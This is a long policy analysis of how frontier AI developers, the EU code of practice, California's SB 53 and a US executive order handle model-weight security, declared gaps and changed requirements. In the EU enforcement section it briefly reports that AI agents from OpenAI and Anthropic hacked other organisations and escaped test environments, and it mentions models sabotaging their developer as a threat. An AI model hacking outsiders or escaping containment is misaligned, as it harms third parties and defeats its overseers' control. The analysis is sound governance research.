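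However, strict phasing would deny the developer even the lowest level because of 40 accounts on an old cluster, so it would still need short plans of action for small lapses. Phasing could also discourage projects that take years. If developers get credit only for the level currently due, they have little reason to negotiate with a chip maker in 2026 over a feature that nobody will ask about until 2029. The SL5 Task Force started at the top of the scale to avoid this delay.

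A practical obstacle is that someone has to write the lower levels, since RAND did not intend its benchmarks as a compliance regime. The dates may also slip. The Defense Department suspended CMMC's second phase four months before it was due to begin, and a voluntary body would find it even easier to postpone a deadline that its members were about to miss.

On balance, phased levels seem the better basis for a developer's status, as long as the developer also reports its work towards higher levels. It could list that work in a plan of action with dates, but would not earn the higher label until the work is complete. Within a level, a short plan could cover lapses that expose little, such as an overdue supplier review. Waivers would then be reserved for unusual cases where the developer can show that the missing control does not open a route for attackers. A fire exit that cannot safely have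 a mantrap might qualify if it opens only from the inside and sets off an alarm.

The task force's six-month goal suggests a useful way to report progress on the plan. A developer is ready for SL5 if it could complete every remaining control within six months, so its readiness depends on its slowest unfinished project rather than the number of controls it has met. The developer in the example has only two controls left, but its chips are not due until 2029, so it will not be ready until mid-2028 at the earliest.

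## Developers' own frameworks: declared gaps, changed requirements and silence

Until a standards body lets frontier developers join with declared gaps, a partner has to rely mostly on safety frameworks, the policies in which developers describe how they will manage severe risks from their models. Each developer writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can rewrite the requirements. A partner reading one may find a disclosed gap, a lowered requirement or no information, and can easily mistake one for another. The developer with 40 password-only accounts could produce any of them:

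| | What the developer publishes | What a partner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed gap | "Forty accounts lack multi-factor login. We will move them by 15 August." | The control is unmet, and the partner can ask about progress in June. |
| Lowered requirement | The control now covers "every account outside older training clusters", and the developer reports it as met. | The developer meets the new wording. The partner has to find the old version to see what changed. |
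| No information | Nothing about logins | Nothing. Every account might have a second factor, or none might. |

The 40 accounts are equally easy to break into in all three cases.

### What four developers claimed in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, so the theft of their weights became a more serious matter. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog from around August that year, compared their security claims:

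| Developer | Claim about current security | Attacker | Plan for more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights | Organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams, but not insiders who can get access to systems that process weights | A later standard, ASL-4, to stop theft by states |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 in place | The one SL2 implies, a lone professional | SL4, for AI that can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost |
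| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | None named | A stricter standard, not yet written |
| xAI | Standards sufficient to prevent theft | "A motivated non-state actor" | None |

None of these plans had a calendar date. Anthropic and Google DeepMind tied their plans to the capabilities of future models, which left each company to judge when its models had those capabilities. The post mentions no outside check of any of the four security claims.

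xAI claimed stronger security than Google DeepMind. A motivated non-state actor could be a crime syndicate with a million dollars, while SL2 is meant to stop one person with $10,000. Neither company had justified its claim, but the post's author found Google DeepMind's entirely credible and xAI's very implausible. The author had not inspected either company's systems and was judging what a technology company can plausibly achieve. Still, a partner may learn more from a modest claim it can believe than from an ambitious one without evidence.

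Three of the frameworks also allowed the developer to do less if its competitors did. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is close to a waiver that the developer must disclose. Anthropic could lower its requirements in a similar situation, but would have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. Google DeepMind said more loosely that it might not adopt its own measures unless others adopted similar ones. A partner would find it hard to tell when Google DeepMind had used that allowance. xAI had no such clause.

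These statements may be out of date, since developers often revise their frameworks. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the insiders it excludes

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The numbers do not match RAND's, and the AI Lab Watch post compares ASL-4 to SL5. ASL-3 has a security standard for theft and a deployment standard for misuse. Anthropic applies ASL-3 to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.

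In October 2024 Anthropic published 17 groups of security controls that it planned for ASL-3. For example, an employee would need a hardware authentication device, a justification and a colleague's approval to reach model weights. The company also planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. It called the descriptions non-binding and said many of the measures were already in place, but did not say which. A partner could use the list to prepare questions, but not to work out which controls Anthropic had implemented.

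About a week before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The change came in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May and replaced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) after six weeks. Version 2.1 had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", the most capable employees acting for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. According to the AI Lab Watch post, the exclusion covered anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

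The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why. For chemical and biological weapons, the company was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights. It also argued that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights, so they added little to the risk. For models that automate research, its main concern was that the model itself would sabotage the company, which it could do without being stolen.

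AI Lab Watch called the exclusion of insiders dubious, arguing that it probably covers many people and that an outsider who hacks one of them can use that person's access. If that is right, the exclusion also weakens Anthropic's claim to stop cybercrime groups. RAND puts crime syndicates and employees with access at the same level, SL3, so a standard that leaves out those employees covers only part of SL3. Anthropic's comparison with jailbreaks also has a weakness, because a thief who published the weights would give many people a model without safeguards.

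Much of this disagreement depends on a number that the changelog doesn't give. Anthropic considers the group of employees small, and its critic considers it large. If an imaginary developer with a similar gap had kept its requirement and recorded a waiver, the entry might read:

> Control 30 requires protection against theft by employees. The security chief exempts 200 employees who use systems that process weights, because the monitoring for those systems is unfinished. The exemption ends on 1 December.

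A partner could ask why 200 people need that access and check in December whether the monitoring works. By contrast, a narrower requirement has no end date or list of people it leaves out, and the developer can report full compliance from the day it takes effect.

Anthropic published the new policy, a marked-up comparison with the previous version and its reasons, though its update log calls the change a minor revision to a footnote. But outsiders can't tell whether the company met the old requirement before changing it. The AI Lab Watch author presumed that it did not. The timing supports that suspicion but does not prove it, since Anthropic might have met the old requirement with measures that were too burdensome to keep. If Anthropic had issued a waiver, outsiders would know that it did not meet the requirement, because a developer only needs a waiver for a control it does not meet.

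### The 2026 rewrite

The 2025 versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced them with Version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4 lists security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 only among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. For models that can automate AI research, the company's own plan includes ambitious security research and close monitoring of its internal work, but does not set a security level.

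Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company will not follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

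Both points seem right. The rewrite lowers Anthropic's binding requirements far more than the 2025 footnote did, but the change is much easier to see because the policy sets out the abandoned ambition next to the current plan. A partner that needs protection against states can therefore tell that the company has not promised it.

Changes to a threshold are harder to notice. Version 3.3, from May 2026, revised the threshold for helping to produce novel chemical or biological weapons, one of the thresholds at which the SL4 recommendation applies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 found that its models may give such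 attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the revision more closely tracks the threat it is worried about, which may well be true. But a partner that reads only "threshold not reached" would not learn that the models might have reached the old one.

### Is a roadmap a plan of action?

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. It is similar to a plan of action, but only in part:

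| Part of a plan of action | Closest equivalent in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| An unmet control | A goal, which need not correspond to any requirement |
| Steps | Some, described in progress updates |
| A closing date | A target date, which Anthropic can move |
| Proof that the item is closed | Anthropic's own assessment |
| A consequence for missing the date | Anthropic has to report the miss in a later Risk Report |

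Anthropic calls the goals public aims rather than hard commitments. It also says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot reach it. The public version leaves out some details to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees can read the full version.

In one of the projects, Anthropic wanted to explore extreme security measures, including isolated networks, and set a deadline of 15 May 2026 for the first phase. On 5 May, it moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted to use the same resources for broader security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and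 planned to deploy some isolated systems for running models soon, but it had not focused on matching physical security because it prioritized other work.

This disclosure is more useful to a partner than a score. RAND's SL5 requires a completely isolated network for storing weights, and the partner can see that Anthropic has started to learn what isolation would involve, that the deadline moved by four and a half months, and why it moved. Under CMMC, a contractor that missed its deadline by that much would lose its conditional status, but Anthropic has no such status.

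The largest security goal is harder to judge. Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of key improvements by 1 July 2027, and in October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security. It introduces the 2027 goal by saying that security depends on the weakest link, which fits poorly with a target that lets it leave a minority of the list unfinished. The unfinished items could all be on the same route to the weights. A partner should ask which improvements Anthropic would refuse to leave out.

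Developers can also remove goals. In October Anthropic retired one on keeping its models in line with its published principles, after acknowledging that it had not tested its arguments as extensively as intended. It also removed a goal on testing its misuse safeguards because it had met that goal early. Anthropic explained both decisions in the roadmap's update log, but a reader who saw only the current list would not know that one goal had been met and the other had partly fallen short.

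### What Risk Reports disclose

The roadmap covers future work. Anthropic reports the current state of its safeguards in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Version 3.4 requires the report to describe the security measures in place and any noteworthy departures from what the previous report described. Anthropic must also disclose when it has redacted something, and it aims to explain briefly why.

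Reports can contain little detail on security. The contents list of Anthropic's first report, from February 2026, shows about one page out of more than 100 for a section called "Notable security controls". The August report discloses a more specific gap, noted by the security blog rud.is (2026), which is that Anthropic's offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. The roadmap sets a goal of keeping central records of all critical AI development, and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour, by 1 January 2027. Together, the two documents come close to an entry on a plan of action, because they name a gap and give a date for work that should help to close it. But readers have to connect the documents themselves, and meeting the goal would not necessarily extend the monitoring to everyone.

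Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions prevent readers from assessing the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the company's board, can also request a review, though The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not requested one. Another review, held about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether the safeguards work.

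METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. The review covered model capabilities rather than security, but a description of security controls could contain similar errors that a public reader would have no way to find.

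### Failures that Anthropic has admitted

In October 2024, after its first year under the policy, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements:

- It completed one round of model evaluations three days late.
- It changed the tasks in one evaluation without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
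- Evaluations in one area did not establish the safety margin that the policy specified.

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than a minimal risk. It then revised the policy to require the evaluations that had been late every six months instead of every three, arguing that rushed tests were of lower quality. So the same announcement disclosed a gap and lowered the requirement. The change may have been sensible, but a later reader who sees evaluations finished on time should know that the company has twice as long to finish them.

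The August 2026 report contains a much larger admission. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers, automated filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

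Anthropic's policy allowed lighter safeguards for trusted users if the company used access controls and monitoring instead. Its October 2024 plans described vetting as a compensating control when a partner needed safeguards adjusted. But many of the contractors' employers lacked screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic was worried about, and nobody reviewed the conversations because the logs were missing.

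When Anthropic found the problem, it had a model search every message people had sent during those months. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testing conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. But finding it also made Anthropic think it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

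Anthropic published the February report while the filters were still off. The report rated the overall risk as very low but left out the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August Anthropic retroactively raised that rating to low. Few organisations publicly correct a safety report, and Anthropic, unlike MORSECORP, did so without a subpoena. However, the public learned about the gap four months after it closed and fifteen months after it opened. A Risk Report can only list problems that the developer has noticed, and nobody had thought to include the platform where this one occurred.

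The report also described a security incident on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. An outsider alerted the company in April 2026, and it contained access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took model weights.

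### What a score of zero means

Most developers have published less. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including one to protect unreleased model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether public evidence showed that the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. They gave a company one point for each indicator with enough evidence and zero for the others.

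The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple worst with 13%. The average for model weight security was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

The three indicators for weight security were evidence of cybersecurity practices for weights, of a programme to detect insider threats, and of limits on which staff could access the weights. The 16 companies could therefore score a total of 48 points. If the indicators count equally, an average of 17% corresponds to eight points, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those five averaged about 53% on weight security, the same as the overall average for all eight commitments. The 17% average is therefore low mostly because the search found nothing for the other 11 companies.

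A zero does not prove that a company's security is weak. As Wang and colleagues point out, the companies had not promised to publish evidence about their weight security, and some may have withheld it to avoid helping attackers. The commitment also made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models. A company with an excellent but secret insider-threat programme would score zero on that indicator. But the developer with 40 password-only accounts could score full marks if it published convincing descriptions of its cybersecurity, insider-threat programme and access limits, because no indicator covers whether every account has a second factor.

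But the zeros do mean that, more than a year after most of these companies had signed, a partner searching their public documents would have found too little to establish that they had kept their promise on any of the three points. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security, and suggest that a company publish a report on what it has done six months after making a commitment. Even a list of finished and unfinished measures would disclose some gaps that the company would otherwise leave unmentioned.

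### Commitments too vague to break

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It assessed what developers promise rather than what they have done. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

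The median of 21% is for a category that combines security against theft with safeguards against misuse, so it should not be read as a security score. It also describes written commitments, and a company might do more or less than it has promised. Anthropic's 34% predates the 2026 rewrite of its framework.

Stelling and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what protection a model will need once it reaches a given level of danger, and to pause if they cannot provide it. Many frameworks instead promise to develop protections later, or say that the company "may consider" a step. A developer can hardly fall short of a commitment like that, so it rarely has a gap to disclose. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might notice broken promises.

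Some commitments in developers' frameworks have become weaker over time without a clear justification. This matters for more than reputation, since laws in the EU and California now refer to these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic's log made it possible to find and dispute the 2025 change to ASL-3. If a developer does not keep a log, a partner can save each version of the framework and compare them. This would show whether a requirement had been narrowed, but not whether the developer had met the old one.

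## The EU code of practice and California's SB 53: law behind self-written claims

Developers write their own security claims, but regulators in the EU and California can now fine them over those claims. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to do this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither law requires a developer to have an assessor confirm its controls before releasing a model.

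### The EU code's security commitments

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the commitments on protecting models from theft.

A signatory first sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities. So a signatory cannot leave out insiders, but the code doesn't specify how skilled an insider the defences must stop. A company could set a goal that covers a careless employee but not a determined engineer, as long as it can justify the remaining risk as acceptable.

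The signatory then has to meet its goal. An appendix lists 25 objectives, each with one or more measures for achieving it. These are five of them:

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent unauthorised network access | Strong access management, including multi-factor login |
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure internal register of the devices and places that hold them |
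| Prevent unauthorised access to weights in use | Confidential computing, which isolates them in protected hardware, "as appropriate" |
| Reduce the risk from insiders and hijacked accounts | A limit on how many people have direct access to the weights |
| Get outside confirmation that security works, if in-house expertise is inadequate | Regular independent reviews, as appropriate |

The register addresses the forgotten copies that RAND warns about. The last row leaves a lot to the signatory's discretion, because it requires an outside reviewer only if the signatory judges its own expertise inadequate.

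A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It may do so for reasons such as the company's organisation or digital infrastructure, and the code does not require proof that the listed measure was impossible. In this respect the code is closer to the customised approach for payment cards than to a compensating control.

The code also allows signatories to phase in security measures as a model becomes more capable, so a half-trained model can have lighter protection than the finished one. Because the phasing depends on capabilities, a delay in replacing an old cluster would not justify lighter protection. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

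The code has no waiver for a signatory that has neither the listed measure nor an adequate replacement. The signatory must assess its own framework at least once a year, record any failures to follow it, and make a remediation plan if there is a risk of further failures. The remediation plan is similar to a plan of action, but has no required closing date. The code does not list the assessment among the documents that signatories must send to the AI Office, although the office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for evidence.

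### A locked room instead of a second login factor

Suppose that the developer with 40 password-only accounts signs the code, and that its Security Goal covers crime syndicates and employees with ordinary access. Multi-factor login is a listed measure, so the developer has to justify its replacement:

> **Objective:** Prevention of unauthorised network access.
> **Alternative:** The 40 accounts accept logins only from terminals in one guarded room. A terminal opens an account only while the door system shows the owner's badge inside.
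> **Evidence:** Testers who knew the passwords tried to log in from outside the room, and from inside it while the owners were away, and every attempt failed.

The badge check is there because the Security Goal includes employees, and a locked room alone would not stop a colleague who knew the password. With the check, that colleague would have to borrow the owner's badge or wait until the owner was in the room, and a candid justification would include both possibilities.

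If these accounts can open unreleased weights, the developer needs a second justification for replacing multi-factor login, because another item in the appendix lists it as a way to prevent unnecessary access to weights. That item also lists a review of who has access at least every six months. The guarded room might keep intruders out but still admit thirty employees who have no reason to use the weights, in which case it would achieve the first objective and fail the second.

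The developer puts the justification in its Model Report, along with its Security Goal, all its security measures and an explanation of how they meet the goal. It must give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The interim report can omit the security section, so the office might first read about the locked room three weeks after the launch. The developer also doesn't need approval before relying on the room, whereas CMMC would require it.

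The AI Office receives the justification through a platform that the European Commission describes as confidential. The public gets only a summary of the Model Report, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. The developer can remove details that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code encourages companies to make information-sharing agreements with licensees and others who build on their models, but it gives partners no right to read the justification, so a cloud host that wants to know about the badge check would have to negotiate for that information.

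The main safeguard against a poor substitute is therefore the AI Office's judgement. The office had about 140 staff in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They can spot a justification that ignores insiders, but they would need the test results, and perhaps a visit, to know whether the badge check works.

### Who signed and what other developers must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter is optional for companies that neither have nor plan to build a model in the highest-risk category, and the list does not show which of the smaller companies signed it.

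Meta is not on the list, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide published by METR, gives it as an example of a developer that declined to sign. The AI Act still applies to a developer that declines if it used at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model that it deploys in the EU, unless the AI Office exempts it. The developer must then show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

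The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a developer that hasn't signed the code could provide a gap analysis, which compares its measures with those in the code. A thorough analysis would be close to a declaration of partial compliance, since it would list each measure the developer lacks and what it does instead. But the guidelines offer it only as an example, and the developer would be writing for the Commission, not for its partners. The guidelines also warn that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission says it will focus on whether they follow the code, although following it does not conclusively prove that they comply with the Act.

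### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' cooperation. In May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but had not yet discussed possible access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. It can now demand documents and access to models, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission still prefers informal compliance talks and plans to use these powers where talks are not enough.

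The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. In the other, the Commission asked developers about outside evaluation, how they monitor models after release, and security, including how they protect models against physical, human and AI-related risks. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents hacked other organisations during tests.

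Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers models on the market but not those still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during tests, but argued that they do once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The dispute also matters for theft, because a thief may copy a model months before its release. Signatories promise to protect models throughout development, but if the lawyers are right, the Commission may find it hard to fine a company for breaking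 this promise before release.

The Commission's public actions so far have not shown how strictly it would judge a replaced control. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may not show this either, because they concern models attacking outsiders, not model theft.

### SB 53 and the published framework

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It requires each of them to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

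The law sets no minimum level of security. A developer satisfies this duty whether it describes defences against a lone professional or against a state. Developers must also describe their approach to using third parties to assess their safeguards, but the law does not require an audit. An analysis for the California Legislature described the bill as taking a "very light-touch" approach that relies on transparency to hold developers accountable.

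A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore exempt older clusters from its login rule, explain why, and still comply with the law. A partner would at least learn about the change without saving and comparing old versions.

Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework, and no frontier developer may make such statements about catastrophic risk. The ban does not cover good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. If a company says it redacted its login arrangements,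 for example, a partner knows to ask about them.

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, would be $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who manage severe risks if they report violations, but unlike the False Claims Act, it does not give them a share of the penalty.

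New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that developers must write more detailed frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The more detailed frameworks could be more useful to a partner because they leave less room for general assurances.

### Four cases under both sets of rules

The two systems would treat the developer with 40 accounts quite differently. In the table, it has signed the EU code and is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full.

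| What happens | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The locked room replaces multi-factor login | The developer has to show the AI Office that the room achieves the same objectives. | This is lawful if the framework allows it. The law has no test of whether the room is good enough. |
| The developer exempts the 40 accounts and replaces nothing | It is not following the code. It has to record the failure and plan a remedy if the failure may continue. | This is lawful if the framework allows it. A material change to the framework needs a published reason. |
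| The developer claims that every account has a second factor, knowing that 40 do not | If the claim is in its answer to a formal request, it risks a fine for misleading information. | If the claim is material, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million. |
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | The developer has to report the theft within five days of learning about it. | It has no duty to report the theft. |

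The EU code is stronger in the first two cases because it gives the regulator an objective against which to judge the developer's choice. SB 53 mostly requires the developer to do what it said it would do, so a company can comply by promising little and keeping that promise, even if its weights are easy to steal.

Under SB 53, stolen weights are a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. If the thief uses the model privately, the developer might never report the theft to the state.

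SB 53 gives outsiders more access to a developer's claims than the EU code does. The framework is public, so anyone can compare it with what the company later does. Under the EU code, the regulator sees far more, but a partner may see only a summary.

### Does liability make developers vaguer?

Critics of liability for statements argue that it gives companies a reason to publish less. The claim "every account has a second login factor" is false if even one account lacks it, so a developer may instead write "we use access controls appropriate to the risk", which can hardly be wrong.

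The wording of SB 53 partly supports this objection. Its good-faith exception covers false statements, but not a developer's failure to comply with its own framework, which the law penalises separately. An honest mistake about the present is therefore safer than a broken promise. If the developer put its plan of action in the framework with a closing date of 15 August and finished on 1 September, it would have violated the framework. A rival that never mentioned its logins would have committed no violation. The fine would probably be small or zero, since it depends on severity, but a cautious lawyer would still advise writing "we aim to finish in August" or putting the date in another document.

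Anthropic's roadmap of non-binding goals looks much like what that lawyer would recommend, but this does not show that SB 53 was the reason. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" in developers' frameworks in 2025, before the law took effect, so liability under SB 53 cannot explain all the vagueness. Anthropic also admitted the gap in its filters in August 2026, when a misleading account of its safeguards could already have brought a penalty, though one company's behaviour is weak evidence either way.

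A better test would be to count the checkable security promises in each framework before and after the law took effect, then compare companies above the $500 million threshold with those below it. If promises became vaguer only among the larger companies, liability would be a likely cause. Both groups are small, so the result would be rough.

A $1 million fine gives a company with billions in revenue little financial reason to weaken a useful statement, but also little financial reason to check that the statement is true, although a public lawsuit might cost the company more than the fine.

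The objection seems right about liability for statements whose content the developer chooses, but it is much weaker when someone else decides what those statements must cover. A signatory of the EU code cannot just tell the AI Office that its access controls are appropriate, because the code lists multi-factor login, and the company must either use it or justify a replacement.

California could get much of the same benefit by adding fixed questions to the framework, such as how many accounts with access to unreleased weights lack a second login factor, and when the developer expects that number to reach zero. A company could redact its answer for security reasons, but readers would see the redaction. The state could also extend the good-faith exception to missed dates if the developer announces the delay promptly. Developers would then risk less by publishing a plan with real dates, but would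 still be liable for falsely claiming they had finished.

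## US voluntary arrangements of 2026: private audits and unpublished criteria

No US federal law requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework or follow one. In 2026 the Trump administration made two voluntary arrangements with them. An executive order in June invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, and in September six companies promised to hire outside auditors. Three of the six are also planning their own standards body. Each arrangement involves checks on developers, but none has yet given partners written information about a particular developer's security.

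### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of these capabilities and to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can:

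- ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose the trusted partners, which get the model early, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

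The government could see a model long before the public does. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the 30-day period for government access comes before the release to trusted partners, not before the public launch. If a developer planned to release a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September.

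A trusted partner is an organisation that receives a model early. It can also be a partner in the usual sense, one that depends on the developer's security. A bank, for example, might use an early model to look for flaws in its own software while also trusting the developer with its customers' data. The bank's own security matters too, because an intruder in its network might be able to use the new model before most defenders had it.

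Section 3 does not require developers to protect their weights or disclose security gaps. The cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements it mentions apply to the government's access, so they seem intended to protect the model while officials test it. During those 30 days, the developer depends on the government's security. If the testing lab had 40 accounts without a second login factor, the developer would need to know when the lab would fix them.

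The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or pre-approval for new models. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that companies could come to be expected to follow the framework. That seems plausible if customers start asking developers whether the government has tested their models, since a developer that had not taken part would have to explain why.

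### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

The framework was due on 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The table shows how little the order and the reporting reveal about the criteria:

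| Part of the arrangement | What the public can find out |
|---|---|
| Who decides whether a model is covered | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials |
| The tests and the threshold | Nothing, because both are classified |
| How long the government has access | Up to 30 days |
| How the government protects the model | The topics, such as insider risk, but not the requirements |
| Who can become a trusted partner | The purpose of early access, but not the criteria |

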